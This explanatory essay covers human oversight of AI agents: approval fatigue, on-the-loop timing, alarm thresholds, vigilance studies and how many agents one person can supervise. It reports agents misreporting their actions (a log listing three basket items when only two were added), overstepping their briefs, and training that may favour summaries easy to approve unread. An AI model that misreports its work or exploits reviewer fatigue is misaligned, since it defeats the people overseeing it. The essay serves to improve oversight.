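Many users eventually turn approval prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that handle files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents and uninformative prompts to 31. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

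An approval record is a poor guide to whether an agent is safe, because people may approve actions without reading them. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation might be able to automate them. But approvals given without reading are not evidence that the actions are safe to automate. Auditing a sample of the approved actions would be a sounder basis for that decision.

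### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that requiring a reviewer can do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on algorithms used by governments, such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding on bail. Most of the evidence he reviewed suggested that people can't do the checking these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations can make them trust wrong answers more.

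Green argues that the requirement gives false reassurance if the checking doesn't work. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will make the final decision, then blame that person when the system fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong face. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers responsible because they chose to use the system.

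Some evidence supports better-designed review. Hossain and colleagues more than halved unsafe approvals by showing people more evidence, and Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepts that research could improve human oversight, but doubts that it can solve the problem. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

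This objection is weaker for many agent actions because the approver can check the relevant facts. A finance director can check whether a customer paid twice, for example, whereas a judge can't check whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Approval should therefore work better for refunds than for ranking job applicants.

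Green's point about blame holds even if the reviewer is good at her job, because someone who gets a request every 48 seconds usually didn't choose the number of agents, the checkpoints or what the screen shows. Green would require public agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that people can oversee it, and to get public approval before adopting it. Before relying on its reviewers, a private firm could at least measure how many errors they catch.

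### Remedies and the evidence for them

Removing some checkpoints may not by itself make people more careful with the rest. Yan asked a second group to set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. However, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Overall, they blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the other group. Yan added some participants to the rules group later without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

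Ranking requests by risk has better support. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. In a third group in Yan's study, an AI model screened the actions first. It let eight through and sent ten to the participants, including all seven that overstepped. The participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18 actions, but they received 44% fewer prompts.

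Software can also stop some bad actions without human review. When Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic block on one agent, harmful actions went through in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. If screening like this cut the supervisor's 75 requests an hour to 15, she would have four minutes for each. She wouldn't see the screen's mistakes, though, so someone should audit what it allows.

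Planted test errors are requests the organisation knows are wrong and mixes in with the real ones. They show how many errors a reviewer catches, which can't be worked out from her approvals alone. The test has to be harmless if she approves it. Anthropic, for example, changed only the text its testers saw, so the dangerous command never ran. In this experiment, Anthropic didn't test whether people become more careful when they know to expect planted errors, so the reason to use them is to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

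A reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the AI's answer, which reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Approval requests normally open with the agent's proposal, so they would need some adapting. The finance director could see the bank entries first, write down what the firm owes the customer, and only then see the agent's figure. This is practical for two refunds a week, but hardly for 75 requests an hour. Recording first judgements also provides a measure of automation bias described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which is how often a person changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the machine's advice.

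### Signs of rubber-stamping

An approval rate near 100% is a reason to check whether the reviewer is missing errors, but it doesn't prove that she is. If only 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Auditing a sample of the approved actions can help distinguish a good reviewer from one who misses errors. If 3% of the approved actions turn out to be wrong and the reviewer has refused almost nothing, she is missing most of the errors.

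Very short decision times are more informative, if the organisation knows how long a request takes to read. Someone who approves a request in three seconds when it takes thirty to read is not reading it. The log should also show whether each person's decisions get faster during the day, because they may become less careful by the afternoon and the average might not show it.

Missed planted errors are the strongest evidence. A single miss is weak evidence, but a reviewer who normally catches 30% of errors would miss ten in a row only about 3% of the time. If most reviewers with the same queue miss them, the organisation should first check the length of the queue and the information each request provides.

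## Watching agents and stepping in

An agent supervised on the loop doesn't wait for answers, so its supervisor has no queue of requests to work through. She may have nothing to do for most of the day and then have to deal quickly with a fault she didn't expect. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), she can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise the problem and has enough control to act on it. A "stop" button gives her control but doesn't help her recognise the problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

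### From briefing to hand-back

The supervisor's work has six steps, and each one makes demands on both her and the software.

| Step | What the supervisor needs | What the software must supply | How the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief the agent | A clear idea of the goal and of what would count as going wrong | A preview of the plan, and limits the agent can't bypass | Nobody writes down a rule that seemed obvious |
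| Observe | Time set aside for watching | A live record of actions and their effects | She follows the agent's account and never checks the result |
| Notice | Knowledge of what normal work looks like | Alarms, running totals and comparisons with the brief | The faulty entry looks like all the others |
| Understand | Enough skill to do the task herself | The evidence behind the action, and a list of what has already taken effect | She fixes one symptom while the cause remains |
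| Intervene | Authority to stop the agent, and practice in doing so | Controls to pause, correct, take over and shut down | The agent stops, but the actions it has queued still go ahead |
| Hand back | Good reason to think the cause is gone | A way to restart from a chosen step with her changes included | The agent resumes its old plan and repeats the fault |

Briefing an agent takes more detail than briefing a colleague. As Baum and colleagues point out, people pick up an organisation's unwritten priorities through training and conversation, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Supervisors can't rely on an agent to learn this way, so they have to write the priorities down. For example, the bookkeeper might tell the invoice agent that keeping a long-standing customer matters more than getting paid a week earlier. She might also tell it to stop and call her before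 sending more than 60 reminders in a morning. Setting this trigger, called an escalation condition, in advance gives her time to think about what counts as alarming.

The brief can also limit the damage from later mistakes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing drafts, doing dry runs and moving deleted files to a recycle bin.

While the agent works, the supervisor should check what it has done as well as what it reports. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who ordered pizza and side dishes through an agent. The log listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

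A long list of actions also makes it hard to see whether the agent is doing what the user wanted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests organising the display around how the user expects the agent to carry out the task. The bookkeeper might then see that the agent had gone against her brief by contacting two customers with open complaints, instead of seeing a separate line for each of forty reminders.

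When a supervisor intervenes, pausing the agent is usually the safest first move because it keeps her other options open. Shutting the agent down could leave work half finished, for example if a refund has left the bank but isn't in the ledger yet. Pausing is a poor choice only if doing nothing is dangerous.

Handing control back to the agent can cause new errors. If the bookkeeper pauses the agent and emails three customers herself, the agent may email them again when it resumes. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research wanted to go back to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. After handing back control, the supervisor should watch the next few actions closely, because her correction may not have fixed the cause.

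### The time condition

A supervisor is really on the loop only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm is done

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends testing this using the shortest observed time to harm, under a realistic workload with several agents running at once. An average would hide the fastest faults, which are the hardest to stop.

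Suppose an agent emails 2,000 customers a price list in which every price is wrong. It sends ten messages a second and finishes in 200 seconds. The bookkeeper checks on it every 15 minutes, so there is only a 22% chance that she looks while it is still sending. She needs 60 seconds to understand the fault and 10 seconds to stop the agent, so although she is nominally on the loop, she prevents an average of only 94 of the 2,000 messages.

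Even constant watching wouldn't help enough. If she noticed the fault after 20 seconds, she would need 90 seconds in total, by which time 900 customers would have the wrong prices. Changing how the agent sends its messages works much better:

| Arrangement | Wrong messages sent before she stops the agent |
|---|---|
| Ten a second, she looks every 15 minutes | About 1,900 on average |
| Ten a second, she watches constantly | 900 |
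| Ten a minute, she looks every 15 minutes | About 87 on average, 162 at most |
| Every message waits 30 minutes, she looks every 15 minutes | None |
| The agent sends 20, then waits for her approval | 20 |

These figures depend on her recognising the fault when she looks. The 30-minute delay works because she sees the outbox within 15 minutes and needs another 70 seconds to cancel everything in it. A one-minute delay would be too short. Unlike the delay, the checkpoint after the first 20 messages also works when she is away.

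A first batch of 20 messages works best for catching faults that affect every message. If a fault affects 10% of messages, a random batch of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. If it affects 1%, the chance falls to 18%. The batch should be random because a list sorted by country, for example, might put all the customers with a foreign currency at the end.

The time until harm also depends on the type of harm. A customer with the wrong price list may not order anything until tomorrow, so a quick correction could prevent most of the loss. If the agent had attached another customer's bank details, the harm would occur as soon as somebody opened the message.

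Counting steps is only a rough substitute for measuring time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps may give a person plenty of time to check a report, but an agent can delete a database in one step. Zhu and Cai note that benchmarks of the longest tasks agents can complete measure length by how long a human takes, so a supervisor can't use them to judge how long she can safely leave an agent alone.

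### Alarms and false alarms

Monitoring software can cut the time it takes to notice a problem from minutes to seconds, but its alarms are often false when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The supervisor therefore gets 2,088 alarms, of which about 4% are real.

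The share of alarms that are real falls further as the agent takes fewer harmful actions. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would give about 220 false alarms for every real one, so the supervisor would have less reason to trust each alarm.

Most monitors score each action and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions. Here is what might happen over the same 100,000 actions, with invented figures for the higher threshold:

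| Threshold | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | 10 |
| High | 60 | 200 | 23% | 40 |

The low threshold catches 30 more harmful actions but raises 1,828 more alarms. If each alarm takes £1 worth of the supervisor's time, catching each extra harmful action costs about £61. That is worthwhile if a harmful action would lose £5,000, but not if it would lose £20.

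This assumes that she reads every alarm equally carefully. If she recognises 90% of real alarms when she gets 260 alarms, but only 50% when she gets 2,088, the low threshold gives worse protection, because she stops 45 harmful actions with it and 54 with the high one.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the threshold as a way to allocate limited human attention. In Turan's model, the reviewer gets tired, so sending her more actions helps up to a point and then makes the result worse. An attacker could exploit her fatigue by flooding her with alarms. Turan hasn't tested the model on people, so we can't tell from it when more actions start to make the result worse.

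The monitor could save the supervisor's attention by matching its response to the stakes. It could automatically pause a suspicious payment and call the supervisor, but list a suspicious calendar entry for review at the end of the day. It could also group alarms with the same cause, so that 2,000 wrong prices would produce one alarm.

AI models can do some of the watching. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five of them as supervisors on 87 agent runs, 25 of which were succeeding. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, prevented a net 29.1 points of damage on the test's scale. GPT-6 Luna interrupted 8 of the 25 succeeding runs (32%). This did little damage in the test because the agents still finished their tasks, but in ordinary work those interruptions might go to a human. If one run in 100 were failing, and a monitor caught every failure but interrupted good runs at that same rate, only 3% of its interruptions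 would be for real failures. The results may also overstate how well the AI supervisors did, since all the failing runs came from three weaker models and a supervisor could have scored well by recognising their style.

### Why watching is hard

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied prolonged watching in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. In two-hour sessions, they missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement.

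Mackworth's volunteers saw the clock hand make a double jump every few minutes. If the invoice agent sends 40 reminders a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the bookkeeper will see a harmful one about every 25 working days. She also has to read a reminder to spot a fault, whereas a double jump is visible at a glance. We therefore can't estimate from the clock experiments how many faults she would miss, but they give little reason to expect her attention to stay steady.

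Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job partly because people are unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She has to handle the cases the designers couldn't automate, which tend to be difficult, and she loses the skills she needs for them because the machine does the routine work that kept her in practice. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that organisations may stop training new experts if agents take over junior jobs. The bookkeeper learned to spot a strange invoice by processing thousands of ordinary ones, and her successor may never get that practice.

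Even a skilled supervisor can struggle to take over after watching passively. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people who used an expert system for a navigation task. After the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the poorer grasp most likely came from a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. More control over the task reduced the problem.

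Passive watching affects the time condition by lengthening the time a supervisor needs to understand a problem. An alarm can alert the bookkeeper at once, but if she hasn't followed the work, she still has to find out which customers are affected and why. Having her do some of the work herself, such as every tenth account, might keep her better prepared than asking her to concentrate harder.

### How well people oversee AI agents

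In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, along with a coding agent that edited their files without asking. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had a fault that the supplied tests caught, and in the rest, it had a fault that they missed. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

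They fixed 28 of 71 silent faults. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did more than the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of this checking couldn't have found the fault. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. They produced evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

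More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that firms should choose supervisors for their knowledge of the work rather than their familiarity with the tool.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They got better at choosing what to check, though they didn't check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice, but telling supervisors what they missed takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

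Seeing the agent fail had a less lasting effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had that sequence, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied whether a better display helps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In one study, participants ran three tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task were wrong. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it. This happened six times, and participants noticed only three times. None of those who noticed got the right answer.

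The researchers then compared three ways to summarise a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still make an error such as copying the wrong price.

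The final design combined the requirements and assumptions with links to the full record. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with it, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 77% with the new design and 73% with the ordinary one. But participants who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. A display can therefore save time and please its users without making them better supervisors, so a buyer should ask how many errors people catch with it.

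These two groups of researchers mostly tested people on checking completed work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people watch an agent use websites and take over whenever they wanted. The websites contained 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden terms. The researchers compared the results with those of people who used the websites themselves.

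In ten of the 16 tasks that Tang and colleagues studied, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone. In four, everybody avoided it either way, and in two, supervisors avoided it less often. Tang and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they report that supervision helped in 14 tasks. The largest gain was for boxes ticked in advance, which 80% of supervisors avoided, compared with 33% of people working alone. For hidden information, the figures were only 33% and 20%.

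Supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. They tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Eight described switching between its written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions as the screen changed.

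All these studies probably make supervision look easier than it is at work, because faults were common and the sessions were short. They don't show how well someone watches an agent that has worked almost perfectly for three months. Many people may not be watching at all by then. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 40.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

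### Do agents wear down their overseers?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. A user has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's plan, tools, reasoning and results, which appear faster than she can read them. To cope, she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. She also does less of the underlying work, so she gets less practice in finding and judging evidence. Because the agent usually succeeds, she has little reason to notice that she is becoming less able to supervise it.

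Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the developer may count her approval as a success. Training could then favour confident, simple summaries that are even easier to approve without checking, which would weaken supervision further. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened with a deployed agent.

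Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is easier than following an agent through a long plan while it acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people improved within one session when they learned what they had missed, which suggests that they can adapt. But regular users of agents did no better than others, so use alone may not teach them much.

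Better explanations and logs won't solve the problem on their own. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they are necessary, but say that people rarely read explanations in depth and may trust a wrong answer more because of them. The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues fits this view well. Better software also can't shorten a supervisor's shift or give her the knowledge she lacks.

The last objection is that supervision will become unnecessary as AI systems get better at doing what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on progress nobody has demonstrated yet, while laws already require oversight. They also argue that training on people's preferences can't replace supervision if people prefer fluent and agreeable systems. These are good reasons to keep supervising today's agents, but they don't settle how much supervision a far more reliable agent would need.

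The evidence for long-term decline is the weakest part of the case. It includes personal accounts, studies of other kinds of AI use, and an experiment that found lower brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. None of it comes from following agent supervisors for months and comparing them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves. Without such a study, loss of skill is a plausible risk of unknown size.

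Many of their remedies are cheap enough to adopt anyway. An organisation can require breaks, rotate people between supervision and other work, and split long watches into shifts. It can plant known errors and give a supervisor a break or retraining if she misses them. It can keep supervision separate from any job whose holder benefits when the agent's work is approved, and remove output targets that discourage careful checking.

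Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors preserve their skills by regularly doing the underlying task without AI. The bookkeeper could handle all the reminders herself one morning a month, starting from the ledger. Doing all 40 would take a few hours and would also show whether she could take over if the agent failed. She should include some difficult accounts, because routine reminders alone would give her little practice for the cases where she is likely to have to step in.

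### What to measure

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Serious harm is usually too rare for a single organisation to measure this reduction directly, so the organisation has to measure the steps that should prevent harm.

| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The share of planted and real faults that the supervisor notices | Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |
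| Quality of intervention | The share of interventions that were needed, fixed the cause and created no new fault | Stopping every run prevents harm but also prevents the work |
| Time | Separate times to notice, understand and act | A good average can hide one very slow response |
| Workload | Alarms per hour, minutes per alarm and her own rating of the effort | Low effort may mean she has stopped looking |
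| Recovery | The time to restore normal work, and any effects that remain | Restoring a file doesn't recall a copy that somebody has already read |

As with approvals, measuring how well a supervisor detects faults requires an audit of what she let pass. Her confidence is a poor substitute, as the 79% figure from Dissanayake and colleagues shows. Their participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. When they found it, they also spent more of that time without typing, so counting clicks and keystrokes could penalise someone who had stopped to think.

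The agent's accuracy doesn't predict the supervisor's workload either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can become less useful once people aim for it. For example, if an employer rewards long review times, people can leave a window open. Supervisors should know what their employer records and why, and the employer should use the results first to change shifts, alarms and displays.

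A drill can test most of these measures together. The organisation runs the agent on a test copy with invented customers, introduces a fault at a time the supervisor doesn't know, and records when she notices, understands and stops it. She then repairs the damage and hands the task back. The drill should happen on a normal day, with her usual number of agents running. If she succeeds in 20 out of 20 independent drills, the organisation can be about 95% confident that she would fail in fewer than 14% of similar cases. That may be good enough when the risk is a wrong price list, but it is weak evidence when the risk is a payment that nobody can recover.

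## How many agents one person can supervise

A supervisor who can stop a faulty agent in time when she oversees only one may be too late when she oversees eight, because she could be busy with another agent when the fault appears. Robotics researchers studied this problem twenty years ago, when they wanted one operator to direct several robots at once. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep usefully at work, and the same measure works for AI agents.

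### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent works acceptably after its supervisor turns away. Interaction time (IT) is how long she then needs to get it working properly again. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, express the attention a robot demands as IT / (IT + NT), the fraction of the operator's time that it takes up. Fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

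fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

A supervisor in an accounts department might oversee agents that match suppliers' statements to the ledger. Each agent works for 30 minutes before it meets an entry it can't match, and she needs 4 minutes to resolve it. Her fan-out is 30 / 4 + 1 = 8.5. If she has eight agents and deals with them in turn, she finishes the round after 32 minutes, two minutes before the first agent needs her again. With nine agents, she would get back to the first agent two minutes late.

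When each intervention takes four minutes, one person can supervise 50 agents only if each agent works well for more than three hours at a stretch.

A longer neglect time isn't always better, because slowing a robot down also lengthens it, as Olsen and Goodrich point out. Conversely, if a new model matches statements twice as fast but gets stuck on the same entries, NT falls to 15 minutes and fan-out to 4.75. The supervisor loses nothing, because half as many agents now do the same work. Better instructions can also take more time to write than they save. An agent that runs for three hours on a brief that takes an hour to write has a fan-out of only 4.

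### What the robot experiments found

Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the idea in *Fan-out* by holding races. Eight people at a time competed for prizes, each using 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once.

| Type of robot | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
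| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The best robots' fan-out was nearly twice as high in the easier maze, with the same robots and controls. A supervisor who can run nine agents on tidy statements may therefore manage only five on messy ones. Each robot also took 25% to 46% more effort when people had to scroll around a smaller screen.

Later experiments show that the number depends on what the supervisor has to do. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones, but could manage the missions and payloads of no more than three. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* found three drones manageable and more than six harder, partly because the drones' tasks affected one another. Going from three drones to six raises the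 number of pairs that could interfere with each other from three to 15. Grouping the drones into teams helped, because participants could direct a team instead of each drone.

In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 participants monitored three to nine simulated automated vehicles and passed any that needed help to another operator. They monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to micromanage and request unnecessary takeovers. A supervisor who also has to fix problems herself can probably handle fewer agents, because she stops watching the others while she fixes one.

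### When several agents need help at once

The fan-out formula assumes that agents need help one at a time. In practice, two may get stuck at once, and one has to wait. Factory engineers have the same problem when one mechanic looks after several machines, and their queueing model gives the average wait.

In this model, NT and IT are exponentially distributed, so most spells are shorter than average, a few are much longer, and the time an agent has already run gives no clue to when it will next get stuck. An agent that needs help stops and waits its turn. With N agents, the share of time when none of them needs the supervisor is

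P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!] × (IT / NT)ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to N

where k is the number of agents that have stopped. She is busy for the remaining 1 − P₀, which is her utilisation. Every IT minutes she spends on interventions buy NT minutes of an agent's work, so the other results follow:

- average number of agents working = (1 − P₀) × NT / IT
- average wait = N × IT / (1 − P₀) − NT − IT

For five agents with NT = 30 and IT = 4, the sum is 2.207 and P₀ is 0.453, so the supervisor is busy 54.7% of the time. On average, 0.547 × 7.5 = 4.1 agents are working, and an agent that gets stuck waits 20 / 0.547 − 34 = 2.6 minutes before she turns to it.

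| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Agents working | Agents waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 2.6 min | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 64% | 3.6 min | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 79% | 6.4 min | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 96% | 15.9 min | 7.2 | 3.8 |

Going from eight agents to twelve adds only about 1.3 working agents. However many agents she starts, the number working can never exceed NT / IT, or 7.5, because keeping that many working takes all her time.

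These agents do no harm while they wait because they have stopped, but an agent with a human on the loop may keep making the same mistake. If it sends ten messages a minute, an average wait of 6.4 minutes would mean 64 more wrong messages.

High utilisation also makes people perform worse. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In an experiment that supports this figure, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and grasp of the situation were significantly worse with 16.

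In the accounts department, seven agents would keep the supervisor busy 72% of the time, so a 70% limit allows her six, even though her fan-out is 8.5. The limit comes from military operators and air traffic controllers, and it is only approximate. The queueing model assumes that she works equally well at any load, which is probably wrong. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings tested 74 people and found that busier people were slower to turn their attention to vehicles that needed it, which left the vehicles waiting longer. The waits in the table are therefore probably too short for eight agents and far too short for twelve.

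### What the formula leaves out

An agent that stops and asks for help is easy to notice. One that confidently matches a payment to the wrong supplier isn't. Cummings and Mitchell added both kinds of delay to the formula as a wait time, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

They then measured the delays. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on two half-hour missions against air defences, changing the plans as events unfolded. A drone in trouble waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem.

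Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% fall came from the on-the-loop version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in future clashes that they lost track of what the drones were doing. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Overall, unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting.

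Including waits lowers the fan-out considerably in the accounts example. With five agents and a 2.6-minute wait, the revised fan-out is 30 / 6.6 + 1 = 5.5, just enough for all five. With eight agents and a 6.4-minute wait, it is 3.9, less than half the number of agents. If faults also go unnoticed for ten minutes on average, the fan-out with five agents drops from 5.5 to 2.8.

Switching between agents also takes time because the supervisor has to recall which supplier the agent was working on and what it had already tried. Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the largest limit on fan-out, whatever the robots could do. It counts as part of interaction time (IT), but people who time only their typing will miss it. If she needs two minutes to recall this before each four-minute intervention, eight agents will keep her busy 93% of the time instead of 79%. The average wait rises to 15.6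 minutes, and only 4.6 agents are working on average. Switching should take less time if the agents all do the same kind of work and each request opens with a short summary of the agent's progress.

Treating stuck agents as a queue also assumes that they fail independently. Zhu and Cai include correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents together. If eight agents run on the same model and a large supplier changes its invoice format, all eight may get stuck within a minute. If the supervisor dealt with them one at a time, the last would wait 28 minutes. It makes more sense to pause them all, look for a common cause and fix it once. A shared fault that doesn't stop the agents is worse, because they all make the same mistake and comparing their outputs won't reveal it.

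Finally, somebody has to check the finished work. If each agent completes a batch of statements every two hours, and the supervisor takes ten minutes to check a batch, eight agents produce about three batches an hour, which take her half an hour to check. She already spends 48 minutes of each hour on interventions. With both jobs, she can keep no more than about 4.6 agents working, compared with 7.5 if she never checks anything. An organisation that ignores checking time may think its supervisors can handle more agents because it hasn't noticed that they have stopped reading the results.

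### Comparison with managers of people

Companies have long argued about a similar number, a manager's span of control, which is how many people report to her. Comparing agents with employees can understate how much supervision agents need. *AI Brain Fry*, a blog about work by theworkforward, estimates that four hours spent managing a person yields about 40 hours of work, while four hours managing an agent yields 168, assuming that "oversight never sleeps". The agents that match statements, however, need four minutes of help for every half-hour of work. At that rate, 168 hours of work would take more than 22 hours of supervision, much of it at night.

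A manager can leave an employee alone for days mainly because the employee does much of the supervising himself. He notices when a figure looks odd, asks a colleague and usually remembers a correction. He also works at about the speed his manager can follow. An agent may do some of this, but its supervisor can't assume it will, and one mistake can reach hundreds of customers before she checks its work.

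Agents are easier to manage in other ways. One change to the instructions can correct all eight copies, and the supervisor doesn't have to help them with careers, illnesses or quarrels. A company therefore can't rely on its usual span of control to decide how many agents to give a supervisor, because the right number could be higher or lower.

Supervising agents adds to the work of supervising people. *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight*, by the consultancy Gartner, advises companies to look at a manager's "span of complexity", which depends on how many agents her team uses, how autonomous they are and how closely their work is tied to business risk. If each of eight employees runs three agents, their manager is responsible for 24 agents as well as eight people. She can't watch all 24 herself, but she has to know whether her staff are watching them. Gartner offers no way to calculate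 complexity. It predicts that firms that widen managers' spans too far will probably have to rehire middle managers, but firms shouldn't base staffing decisions on that forecast.

### The strain of supervising several agents

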